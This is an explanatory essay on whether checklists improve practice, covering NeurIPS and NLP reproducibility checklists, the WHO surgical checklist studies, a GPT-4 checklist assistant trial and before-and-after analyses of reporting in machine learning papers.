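# Checklists in machine learning practice and whether they changed it

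## What kinds of checklist does machine learning use, and what would count as success?

A checklist is a fixed list of items that people mark off as they work, so that they don't skip steps they already know to take. Boeing introduced pre-flight checklists in 1935 after a prototype aircraft crashed, as Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues recount in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), and surgeons adopted them much later. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, adopted checklists in the late 2010s. Researchers were having trouble repeating one another's experiments, and companies were putting learned models into products that ordinary software testing did not cover well.

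Machine learning now uses four main kinds of checklist. A reporting checklist is a form on which authors state whether a paper contains certain information, such as the hyperparameters (the settings that researchers choose before training a model). A readiness rubric is a list of tests used to score how well an engineering system is tested and monitored; Google's ML Test Score is the usual example. A model card is a short structured document describing a model's intended use, data, performance and limits. A pre-deployment evaluation protocol is a fixed sequence of tests, thresholds and sign-offs that a developer says it will complete before releasing a model. Such protocols come mostly from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They publish their thresholds and the safeguards attached to them in a policy called a frontier safety framework,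 and report the test results in a system card, a longer safety and evaluation report released with the model.

| Kind | Who completes it, and when | Who reads it | A typical item | The result it should improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting checklist | Authors, when they submit a paper | Reviewers, then other researchers | Does the paper include clearly defined error bars? | Other teams can reproduce the findings |
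| Readiness rubric | Engineers, before launch and at intervals afterwards | The team and its managers | Can the team quickly return to an earlier version of the model? | Fewer failures in live service |
| Model card | The model's developers, on release | People deciding whether to use the model | For which uses is the model unsuitable? | Fewer harmful or unsuitable uses |
| Pre-deployment evaluation protocol | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers, before release | Company decision-makers, later regulators and the public | Does the model give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon? | Dangerous models stay unreleased or get adequate safeguards |

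A bad answer has more serious consequences in some kinds of checklist than in others. A protocol with a threshold is a gate, meaning a check whose failure is supposed to stop a submission or a release, but an empty field in a model card normally stops nothing. Some kinds are also much easier to verify, meaning that someone or something other than the person who gave an answer can check it. A reviewer can compare an author's answers with the paper, but hardly anyone outside a company can inspect its engineering systems or its unreleased models.

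### From a ticked box to a better result

For a checklist to improve results, people must adopt it and answer it accurately, it must change what they do, and that change must improve the outcome. The item about error bars on the form for the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in the field, shows how each of these four steps can fail.

An error bar is a mark on a graph that shows how uncertain or variable a result is. Training the same model twice from different random starting points gives different scores, so a method that beats its rival by half a point may only have had a lucky run. A conference can ask for error bars on a checklist, but this has no effect if the checklist is optional and authors ignore it.

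Even if every author completes the form, some answers may be wrong. An author might tick "yes" because the graphs have error bars, even though the paper doesn't say what the bars represent. They might show the standard deviation, which is the spread of the individual runs, or the standard error, which is the uncertainty of their average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With five runs, the standard deviation is about 2.2 times the standard error, so a reader who guesses wrong will badly misjudge how noisy the result is.

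Accurate answers don't necessarily change anything either. If an author has always drawn error bars and answers "yes", or never has and answers "no", the paper is the same as it would have been without the form. Surface compliance, which means completing the form without doing, or thinking about, what it asks, can therefore happen with accurate answers as well as with a false "yes".

A checklist can change researchers' behaviour without improving the outcome. Suppose it prompts an author to run each experiment five times and define the error bars properly. The error bars show how much results vary with the random starting point, but not whether the author tuned every method equally thoroughly, so an unfair comparison can still lead readers to a false conclusion. Pineau and colleagues cite studies in which newly proposed methods often did no better than older ones once researchers searched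 the hyperparameters more thoroughly.

### What each type of evidence can show

Most published figures on checklists are counts of answers, which organisers can collect easily. For example, 36% of NeurIPS 2019 submissions marked error bars as "not applicable". That figure shows that authors completed the form and what they claimed, but somebody has to look at the papers to find out whether the claims were true. Self-reports and audits can differ widely. *Compliance with the World Health Organization’s surgical safety checklist* surveyed 172 Ethiopian health facilities and found that their surgical checklists were 81% complete according to the facilities' own reports, but 60.8% complete according to an audit of patient charts.

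Researchers can use before-and-after comparisons to measure behaviour or outcomes directly. If 40% of a conference's papers had error bars the year before it introduced a checklist and 60% had them the year after, the increase might still have happened without the checklist. Reviewers may have grown stricter, or a popular plotting tool may have started to draw error bars by default.

Comparing conferences can remove some of the change that would have happened without a checklist. In an invented example, a conference that introduced a checklist went from 40% to 60%, while a similar conference without one went from 40% to 55% over the same period. The estimated effect of the checklist is the difference between the two changes, (60 − 40) − (55 − 40), or 5 percentage points instead of 20. This estimate assumes that both conferences would have changed by the same amount without a checklist, which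 is doubtful when a conference adopts one because its community has begun to care about the problem.

Randomised trials don't need this assumption because they assign the checklist at random. Biomedical researchers have run one on a journal's reporting checklist. Even so, a trial that records only whether papers contain error bars can test whether the checklist changed behaviour, but not whether the findings became more reliable.

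For some checklists, none of these designs is practical. A frontier developer makes a handful of major releases a year, and nobody will randomise which ones get safety tests. The remaining option is to write case histories that reconstruct how an evaluation led a company to delay or alter a particular release. A well-documented case can prove that a protocol sometimes changes a decision and show how, but not how often. Companies also have obvious reasons to publicise the cases that flatter them.

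### The surgical safety checklist

The standard example of a checklist that works comes from surgery, as does one of the best-known disputes over whether checklists work. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the previous hour.

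Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 consecutive patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Both drops were statistically significant.

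The team also measured behaviour, which many checklist studies leave out. Staff carried out all six of the safety measures that the researchers tracked for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after it, so there is evidence for the third step as well as the fourth. But the two are less closely linked than the averages suggest. At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients who received all six measures only went from 94.1% to 94.2%. The introductions and briefings may have caused that fall, since the researchers could not measure how faithfully teams carried them out, or something other than the checklist may have. Haynes and colleagues call the mechanism unclear. They mention the Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better when they know they are being studied, although they found that having an observer in the room made no difference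 to the result.

A much larger study five years later had a very different result. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals over two three-month windows, one ending three months before each hospital introduced its checklist and one starting three months after. The first window included 109,341 procedures and the second 106,370. After adjustment for patient differences, the risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations in every reporting period after June 2010.

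| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 8 volunteer pilot hospitals, with local leaders and training | 101 Ontario hospitals, under a public reporting rule |
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Evidence of use | Researchers tracked six safety steps | Hospitals reported their own compliance |

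In *When checklists work and when they don’t*, Atul Gawande defended the checklist he had helped develop, partly by arguing that the Ontario study was too small to detect a modest benefit, especially since a fifth of the procedures were eye operations, which almost nobody dies from. He is partly right. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That range includes the 18% reduction that, by his account, American veterans' hospitals achieved with a day of team training, but nothing close to the near-halving reported in 2009. Urbach and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths when they looked only at emergency operations or at patients admitted to hospital, where the risks were higher.

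Gawande also thought that three months was too soon to look. The Ontario team had tried longer and shorter windows, however, with similar results.

His more serious complaint was that nobody knew whether the surgical teams had used the checklist at all. He pointed to British hospitals that almost universally reported adoption, where observers saw staff follow the critical elements in 9% of cases. In Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, Bryce Taylor and three co-authors, two of whom had led Toronto's part in the 2009 study, added that nobody audited Ontario's compliance reports. Later fieldwork makes the suspicion credible. In *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) observed 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital and found that nurses often ticked every compliance box before the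 team had reached those steps. The boxes for the final debriefing were always ticked, though the nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs". The nurses filled in the boxes because managers followed up on empty ones. The study shows how near-perfect compliance figures can arise without compliance, but it covers a single hospital several years after the mandate, so it can't establish how common the habit was in 2010.

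A related explanation is that teams read out the items but otherwise worked as before. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, argues in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that the real purpose of the list is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, and that this takes training and support that a mandate does not provide. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals in the study reported using some special intervention or educational programme, though it is unknown how substantial these were.

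The remaining possibility is that the checklist never had as large an effect as the 2009 study reported. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, remarked that few of their critics had considered this. Many items on the checklist had been standard practice in North American hospitals for years, which left less to improve, and the claimed benefit exceeded the combined benefit of the individual items. They also described a bias in some before-and-after studies. Staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, so a study that includes only patients with a completed checklist leaves out many of those most likely to die. The 2009 study enrolled consecutive patients, so this bias should not explain its result.

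*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist one at a time, in random order, with those still waiting serving as controls. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the second figure covers only the 2,263 procedures in which staff used all three parts of the list. When the researchers included all 3,083 procedures after the switch, the reduction shrank from 8.4 to 7.5 percentage points, which is still large. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that chance could explain. The trial had only five units to randomise, and the mix of operations changed considerably while it ran, although the effect on complications remained after the researchers adjusted for that change.

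Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also found fewer complications and deaths with the checklist. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, rated confidence in all three as "critically low", partly because of how they combined results, and noted that most of the underlying studies were observational. On this evidence, the checklist seems likely to reduce complications when teams really carry it out. Its effect on deaths is much less certain, and Ontario's compliance figures are not enough to tell whether its hospitals tested the checklist fairly.

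## What do conference checklists ask, and are the answers accurate?

The designers of the NeurIPS checklist proposed it in late 2018 in response to recurring gaps in the experimental methods of machine learning papers. They drew heavily on a form that the journal *Nature* used for life-science articles. Researchers with papers accepted at the 2018 conference tried an early version in January 2019, when they submitted their camera-ready (final) copies. According to Pineau and colleagues, the organisers used the researchers' comments to clarify the wording and trim redundant questions. They then made the form compulsory for the 2019 conference, requiring authors to complete it twice, on submission in May and with the camera-ready copy in October.

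The 2019 form had 17 items. Authors answered each one "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and could add a comment. Three items concerned models and algorithms, including whether the paper linked to its source code and listed the other software that the code needs. Three more concerned theoretical claims. The other 11 were about experiments, including how the authors split their data between training and testing, which hyperparameters they tried, how many times they ran each evaluation, and what computers they used. A reader could check most of the answers by looking in the paper.

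Later versions covered much more. In March 2021, the NeurIPS programme chairs presented a new form to authors in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). The 2022 version had 18 questions in five groups (NeurIPS, 2022). Authors also had to say whether they had described the limitations of their work, discussed its possible harms to society, named the licences of any data and code they reused, and reported what they paid crowdworkers.

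By 2024 the organisers had rearranged the form into 15 questions, and authors had to justify every answer in writing. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) lists the questions in full. Some are harder to check than those of 2019. The first, for example, is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions, which nobody can judge without understanding the paper.

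| Conference | Items | What the form covers | Explaining an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17 | Models and algorithms, theory, experiments | Optional comment |
| 2022 | 18 | Adds limitations, ethics, harms to society, reused data and code, human participants | Optional justification of one or two sentences |
| 2024 | 15 | Similar ground, with a separate question on safeguards for risky data and models | Justification for every answer |
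| 2026 | 16 | Adds the use of language models in the research | Space for a justification under every answer, though the guidelines call it optional |

The organisers also made some items more exact. In 2019 the item on error bars was just "Clearly defined error bars". Under the current guidelines, authors should answer "yes" only if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also state what source of variation the error bars capture and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error.

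### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist, which does not count towards the nine-page limit on a paper's main text. The sixteenth question is whether the paper describes any important or unusual use of a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce and analyse language) in its research methods. Authors don't have to declare a model that only helped with writing or formatting.

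Under the NeurIPS guidelines as printed on 13 April 2026, papers without the checklist face desk rejection, which is rejection without a full review. Reviewers, ethics reviewers and the area chairs who supervise the reviewing can see the answers. If a paper is accepted, its authors revise the form where necessary and NeurIPS publishes it with the paper, so anyone can compare the answers with the text.

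A paper can be rejected for leaving out the checklist, but answering "no" to a question is generally not grounds for rejection, which was also the rule at NeurIPS in 2021. Authors may say that they left out error bars because the extra runs would cost too much, or that they can't share their code because it is proprietary. This gives authors less reason to lie, but the form is stricter about some questions. It warns that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" to the question about claims or, if the paper has experiments, to the one about reproducing the main results.

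No rule requires anyone to check the answers. The guidelines say the organisers will ask reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. The 2026 conference handbook is weaker and tells reviewers to "feel free" to use the checklist as a tool.

The guidelines can also confuse authors who answer in good faith. They define "NA" at the top as either "not applicable" or "not available", but under the question on error bars it means that the paper has no experiments. An author who ran experiments but didn't calculate error bars could choose "NA" under the general definition, even though the specific one requires "no".

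The written justifications make some answers much easier to check. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a study of how email assistants handle differently worded requests, includes a completed 16-question form with ten answers of "yes", five of "N/A" and one of "no". The justification for the answer on statistical significance names the tests used and the section that describes them, so a reviewer can check it quickly. The "no" is also easy to check, because the paper did not include its code. The answer on licences is harder to assess. The question covers both crediting the creators of existing data and software and stating the licence terms, but the justification for the "yes" mentions only the credit. The answer may still be right, but a reviewer would have to search the paper to find out.

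### The 2019 reproducibility programme

The compulsory checklist was one part of a three-part programme NeurIPS ran in 2019 to improve reproducibility. Reproducibility usually means that an independent team can reach the same conclusions from what the authors shared. Pineau and colleagues define it more narrowly, as redoing an experiment with the same data and analytical tools.

NeurIPS also expected authors to release their code if an accepted paper presented experiments with a new algorithm, but it did not enforce this policy. Authors had until the camera-ready deadline in October to release the code. They could submit a new version of the program instead of the one they had run, and they could leave out confidential data or proprietary software if they explained what was missing.

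The remaining part was a reproducibility challenge, in which volunteers chose accepted papers and tried to reproduce their findings. Participants from 73 institutions signed up for 173 papers, about one in eight of those accepted, often as a final project for a university course. Reviewers assessed 84 of their reports. The challenge tested reproducibility, which the checklist is supposed to improve, but it could not show whether the checklist had helped, because the volunteers picked their own papers, there was no comparison group without a checklist, and the organisers found most reports too nuanced to reduce to a single score.

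The most striking change was in code sharing. Fewer than 50% of NeurIPS 2018 papers had code by the camera-ready stage, compared with 74.4% in 2019. NeurIPS introduced its code policy and checklist together, so the increase can't be credited to either alone. At ICML, another large machine learning conference, the organisers strongly encouraged authors to submit code in 2019 and warned that they would consider its availability when choosing papers. The share of ICML papers with code rose from 36% at submission to 67% at camera-ready, not far below the 40% and 74.4% at NeurIPS. ICML didn't adapt the NeurIPS checklist until its 2020 conference, so a conference could apparently reach about two-thirds without one. Estimating the checklist's effect properly would also require ICML's 2018 figure, which Pineau and colleagues do not give.

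The 40% figure for NeurIPS 2019 covers all 6,743 submissions, while the 74.4% figure covers only the accepted papers, about a fifth of them. Some authors, particularly those in industry, added code between the two stages, but some of the difference could arise because papers with code were more likely to be accepted.

On the checklist, 97% of submissions claimed to describe their mathematical setting, algorithm or model clearly. Pineau and colleagues expected all papers to do this, and suggest that the other 3% may reflect how authors read the question. They were more surprised that 36% of submissions called error bars inapplicable, since 87% claimed to define the measures or statistics they reported.

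Papers without experiments can't explain most of the 36% of submissions that marked error bars "not applicable." On 89% of the same forms, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments, so at most 11% of submissions had no experiments. Even if all of those marked error bars "not applicable," at least another 25% of submissions did so although their authors said they had described experiments. Some may have had good reasons, such as a method that gives the same result on every run. Others probably chose "not applicable" where "no" would have been more accurate.

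When the organisers asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had been useful for evaluating a submission, 34% said yes. Those reviewers also gave higher scores, which Pineau and colleagues take as a sign that the checklist helped both reviewers and authors. But reviewers who liked a paper may have been more generous about its checklist, or careful teams may have produced both better papers and more informative answers.

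For many questions, submissions that answered "yes" were accepted more often. Pineau and colleagues caution that the paper's topic or its reviewers' expectations might explain this. Whatever the cause, authors who learn of the pattern have a reason to answer "yes" when in doubt. At some natural-language-processing conferences, some authors answered "yes" to every question.

Pineau and colleagues wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the three parts of the programme had improved the quality of submitted or published papers. Their open questions included what authors gain from completing the checklist, whether it makes the final paper sounder or clearer, and how accurate the answers are.

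### Did the authors who claimed to provide code provide it?

The 2019 programme produced some evidence on accuracy, but only for the item about code. Authors said they provided code for about 40% of submissions, or roughly 2,700. The organisers also asked reviewers whether each submission came with code, and counted a claim as confirmed if at least one reviewer said it did. They confirmed 71.5% of the claims this way, which leaves about 770 unconfirmed.

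Some of these 28.5% of authors may have answered accurately, as reviewers may have missed a link in an appendix or never opened the supplementary files. Others may have made an honest mistake, misreading the item and ticking "yes" because they planned to release their code on acceptance, which was all that the code policy expected of them.

The rule could also confirm false claims, because one mistaken reviewer was enough even if every other reviewer of the paper had reported no code. Suppose three reviewers read a paper that has no code, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting some. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the code exists but each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of overlooking it, the chance that all three do is only 0.4³, or about 6%. On these invented numbers, the rule is much more likely to confirm a false claim than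 to miss a true one.

Real reviewers' mistakes are probably not independent. If the only link to the code is in an obscure footnote, all three may miss it. All three could also see the author's checklist, and some may have repeated its answer without looking for the code. In both cases, extra reviewers reduce errors less than the calculation suggests.

Even when reviewers were right that code was available, they had confirmed only that some code was there. The checklist item also covered the software that the code depends on, and a reviewer who noticed an attached file might not know whether it was complete or would run. Reviewers reported 5,298 times that code was available, but said they had looked at it in only 2,255 of those cases (43%). They found it useful for their review 1,315 times.

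Pineau and colleagues also report no figure for authors who answered "no" but had supplied code, and no similar check of the 74.4% at camera-ready or of the other 16 items. A link to code is one of the easier items to verify, while a reviewer has to read closely to notice missing details about data processing or hyperparameter searches. We therefore can't use the 71.5% to estimate how accurate the answers to those items are.

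### A language model as checker

Reviewers have little time to compare 15 answers with a long paper, and a language model can do it in minutes. At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors an optional assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to check their checklist answers before they submitted. For each question, the model received the author's answer and justification and the text of the paper and its appendices, up to 15,000 words for the longest papers. It returned comments and a verdict of "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement". Only the authors saw the results.

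Authors made 234 submissions to the LLM checklist assistant, covering 184 papers, and gave 78 responses to a follow-up survey. Over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and a similar share planned to revise their paper or their checklist. *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, a shorter account of the same trial by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, reports that 59 of 65 respondents had expected the assistant to be useful and 46 still thought so afterwards.

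Of the 52 respondents who described a problem, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate, the most common complaint, and another 14 said it was too strict. Many said it asked for information that was already in the paper. It once mistook a thought experiment for a real one and requested details of the set-up. Another time, it concluded from a discussion of interpretability (how well people can understand a model's workings) that the research had involved human subjects. It could not read figures or follow links, so it could miss evidence that a human reviewer would find. The assistant used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and a newer one might make fewer of these mistakes.

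The assistant marked between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers on every form as needing improvement. We can't infer from this how many answers were wrong, because the assistant also marked answers whose justifications were merely thin, and the researchers did not have experts check the forms independently. The authors themselves provided better evidence of errors. Two respondents said they would correct an answer they had got wrong. Authors submitted the same paper twice on 40 occasions, and in 22 of these they changed at least one answer. One of the 22 replaced a form full of placeholders, and most of the others changed a single answer. For example, three authors switched from "no" to "yes" on error bars. The forms don't show whether they had added error bars to the paper or noticed that it already had some.

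Many of the revisions changed the checklist answers rather than the research. In the survey, 14 respondents planned to write fuller justifications, while 6 planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing resources. In 39 of the 40 resubmissions, authors rewrote at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. A fuller justification can help a reviewer find evidence in the paper, but it doesn't add any.

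The participants volunteered, which limits what the survey can show. Authors heard about the assistant through a blog post eight days before the abstract deadline, and those who signed up were presumably more interested in language models, or more careful about their checklists, than the average author. The 184 papers were about 1% of the 17,491 that the conference received. Only about a third of those eligible answered the follow-up survey.

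Goldberg and colleagues tested for selection bias by comparing how optimistic respondents and non-respondents to the follow-up survey had been about the assistant before using it. The two groups had been about equally optimistic, and the researchers concluded that selection had not seriously distorted the results. But the comparison can't rule out the most worrying kind of bias, in which people's experience with the assistant affected whether they responded. Authors who received a page of mistaken criticism might have been less inclined to fill in another survey, however optimistic they had been at first.

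The self-reports have limits. Shortly before a deadline, respondents described how useful the advice seemed and what they intended to do with it, and some added that they had no room left for the changes. The researchers did not compare the final papers with those of similar authors who had not used the assistant. They say they can't attribute the revisions to it and recommend a randomised trial. In a separate test, a second language model raised the assistant's scores on 14 of the 15 questions by rewording the justifications without changing the papers.

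NeurIPS (2024) concluded that such a tool could help authors but might be a poor substitute for human review. For 2026, the conference planned an experiment in which reviewers may use a language model it supplies on some of their papers but no language model on the rest. The handbook describes the model as support for reviewing in general and does not specifically assign it to verify the checklist, so reviewers still decide for themselves whether to check an author's answers.

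## Did reproducibility checklists change what papers report?

Two research teams have studied how reporting changed after machine learning conferences introduced checklists, and their results seem to conflict. Biomedical journals provide better-controlled evidence, including the randomised trial mentioned earlier.

### Language-processing conferences before and after 2020

Natural language processing (NLP) conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four of these conferences in 2020 and 2021. Across all checklist items, 62.7% of the answers were "yes".

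Nobody had collected such answers before 2020, so the researchers needed another baseline. Dodge, Smith and three colleagues had previously read 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, an earlier edition of one of the same conferences, and noted which of ten kinds of information each contained. Researchers whose papers were accepted in 2020 and 2021 claimed to report eight of the ten more often. These included hyperparameters, summary statistics such as error bars, and the computation needed to run the model.

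The improvement then seems to have stopped. The share of "yes" answers to any item differed by at most 6.6 percentage points between conferences, after the researchers excluded one conference that let authors leave answers blank and an item whose wording had changed. They concluded that reporting had stagnated, although four conferences in about a year can't show much of a trend.

The comparison with 2018 is the weak point because people checked the older papers by hand, while authors described the newer ones themselves. Suppose half of all papers in both 2018 and 2021 gave the range of hyperparameter values tried. Someone checking by hand would find 50% in 2018. If a quarter of the authors who left the range out in 2021 ticked "yes" anyway, the forms would show 62.5%. Reporting would seem to have risen by 12.5 percentage points even though it had not.

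The size of this error can be roughly estimated for code. Authors claimed to link to code in 45.9% of the language-processing submissions. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of such claims. If the same share held here, about 33% of the submissions would have linked to code. There is no comparable figure for the other items.

The 2018 sample had only 50 papers, so an item that half of all papers report could easily appear in anywhere from 36% to 64% of the sample. Magnusson and colleagues also point out that the earlier team looked only at papers with experimental results, for which more of the items are relevant. That probably makes the 2018 rates too high and the improvement too small, so the two biases partly offset each other, though nobody knows by how much.

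Some authors appear to have filled in the forms carelessly. In general, submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. But 664 submissions, or 6.4%, had "yes" for every item, and their acceptance rates were 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below their conference's average, although the trend predicts above-average rates. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box just to get past the form. At the conference that allowed blanks, another 89 authors left the whole form empty, and reviewers were even less impressed by their papers.

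These 664 forms are too few to explain a large improvement. Even if all of them were worthless, they would add at most about six points to the "yes" rate for any item. Authors who answered most questions honestly but exaggerated on one or two could have raised the rate by more, and their forms would look normal.

### Seven kinds of information in 56,800 papers

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, avoided self-reports by having a language model read the papers. They collected 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, and kept the 52,328 that described empirical research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash looked in each paper for seven things:

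- a link to the code
- an openly available dataset
- how the authors split their data between training and testing
- pseudocode, which is an outline of an algorithm in structured steps
- the hardware
- the software, with version numbers
- the experimental setup.

The researchers checked the model's answers by labelling 160 randomly chosen papers themselves. The model was right about hardware for 97.5% of the papers and about code for 93.1%, but about the experimental setup for only 80%. It read only the text of each paper, without opening links or separate supplementary files. A paper therefore counted as sharing code if it gave the code's location, even if the code was incomplete or didn't run.

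Reporting improved between 2014 and 2024. The share of papers with code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share using open datasets rose from 68% to 91%. The share with at least five of the seven kinds of information rose from 8% to 43%.

Code sharing was already rising quickly before any of the five conferences had a checklist. At NeurIPS, which made its checklist compulsory in 2019, it grew by 5.04 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2018 and by almost as much, 4.91 points a year, from 2019 to 2024.

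To test this more generally, Coakley and colleagues fitted one straight line to the years before each conference's checklist and another to the years after it. Doing this for seven kinds of information at five conferences gave 35 pairs of slopes. If checklists made no difference, each later slope would be about as likely to be steeper as shallower, so 17 or 18 of the 35 should be steeper, and 15 were. The probability of getting at least 15 by chance is 0.84, so the result gives no sign that checklists sped up the improvement. Passing the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would have required at least 23 steeper slopes.

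| Conference | What it introduced, according to Coakley and colleagues | Years in the "after" period | Slopes that became steeper | Hardware reporting, points a year, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist, 2019 | 6 | 5 of 7 | 0.81 and 11.74 |
| AAAI | Checklist, 2021 | 4 | 1 of 7 | 1.05 and 1.92 |
| IJCAI | Checklist, 2021 | 4 | 4 of 7 | −0.34 and 1.23 |
| ICLR | Optional reproducibility statement, 2022 | 3 | 3 of 7 | 1.62 and 2.17 |
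| ICML | Checklist, 2023 | 2 | 2 of 7 | 1.56 and 7.35 |

Two of the conferences are poor tests of a checklist. ICLR only invited authors to add a statement, and ICML's "after" period has just two years, so its later slopes are the differences between 2023 and 2024. The results still don't support checklists when these conferences are excluded. Without ICLR, 12 of 28 slopes became steeper, and without either conference, 10 of 21 did.

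Nine of the 35 pairs also concern information that the conference never asked for. ICLR's guideline, for example, covered code and data but not hardware. Of the 26 pairs that a form or guideline covered, 12 became steeper (46%), compared with 3 of the other 9 (33%). A working checklist would produce a difference in this direction, but with so few pairs it could easily be chance.

### What the slope test could miss

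A checklist could have worked without making the slopes steeper. The simplest reason is that a percentage can't rise above 100. The share of papers using open datasets had reached 91% by 2024. At AAAI it had been growing by 4.66 points a year before the checklist, a pace that would take it from 91% to 100% in about two years. Growth had to slow eventually, with or without a checklist. Open-dataset slopes became shallower at AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS, and these three results count against checklists in the test.

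The test also measures lasting changes in the speed of improvement, so it could miss a single jump. For example, a conference's checklist might raise the share of papers that describe their hardware from a steady 40% a year to a steady 60%. That is a large effect, but the test would miss it because the slope is zero both before and after. If the share had been rising slowly before the jump and stayed flat afterwards, the test would even count the change as a slowdown.

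This matters because Magnusson and colleagues reported an early rise followed by a plateau for the language-processing conferences. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Coakley and colleagues provide good evidence that checklists did not generally make reporting improve at a faster rate, but weaker evidence that they had no effect at all.

The end of the "before" period at ICML is also uncertain. Coakley and colleagues date its checklist to 2023, but Pineau and colleagues wrote that ICML adapted the NeurIPS form for its 2020 conference. If ICML authors were already using a form in 2020, the "before" line includes three years in which a checklist could already have affected what papers reported.

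The coin-toss comparison also doesn't account for the size of each change. Hardware reporting at NeurIPS went from growing by less than a point a year to growing by nearly 12, while open-dataset use at ICLR went from falling by 0.38 points a year to falling by 0.01, and each counts as one steeper slope. The 35 slopes aren't independent tosses either, because the same papers supply all seven slopes at each conference.

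Finally, Coakley and colleagues say they could not control for authors choosing where to submit. Researchers who dislike paperwork might avoid a conference with a checklist, which would make the checklist look more effective than it is. But many researchers submit to several of these conferences, and someone who learned to describe their hardware for NeurIPS might keep doing so at ICML. That would raise reporting at both and hide part of the effect. When Coakley and colleagues pooled all five conferences and split the data at 2019, five of the seven slopes became steeper. Habits spreading from NeurIPS could explain this, but so could other changes in the field around 2019.

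### Was NeurIPS different?

Five of seven slopes became steeper at NeurIPS, compared with 10 of 28 at the other conferences. An effect should be easiest to see at NeurIPS because it introduced its checklist first and has the most years of data afterwards. But this interpretation was made after the fact. Coakley and colleagues did not set out to test whether NeurIPS was special, and one of five conferences will usually look better than the rest. Even for a single conference, at least five of seven slopes would become steeper about 23% of the time if each were an independent coin toss.

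The change in hardware reporting is harder to dismiss. Growth of 11.74 points a year adds up to almost 59 points between 2019 and 2024, and no other slope in the study changed as much. The NeurIPS form has included a question about computing resources since the beginning. At ICLR, whose guideline did not mention hardware, the growth rate rose by only about half a point a year.

AAAI and IJCAI also asked about hardware, but growth there rose by only 0.87 and 1.57 points a year, respectively. Asking was evidently not enough to produce the change at NeurIPS.

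Part of the NeurIPS increase could come from what authors wrote in the checklist itself. Under its current rules, NeurIPS publishes the completed checklist with the paper. If the file that Gemini read included the checklist, a paper would have counted as reporting hardware even if its authors named the graphics processors only there. Coakley and colleagues say they left out figures when they extracted the text, but they don't mention leaving out checklists. Readers would still have gained the information, so this would be a real effect of the checklist, but on what authors reported in the form rather than in the paper.

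Searching the files again with the checklists removed would settle the question. Until someone does, hardware reporting at NeurIPS is the best candidate for an effect of a machine learning checklist on what papers report, though authors need only a sentence to report their hardware.

### How much of this research can others reproduce?

Coakley and colleagues also estimated that the share of papers an independent team could reproduce rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They multiplied the share of papers with code and open data by success rates from an earlier study, and did not try to reproduce any of the papers.

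In 2024, 64% of papers had both code and an open dataset, and another 27% had an open dataset but no code. The earlier study had reproduced 86% of papers with both and 33% of papers with data alone. The estimate is therefore

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64.

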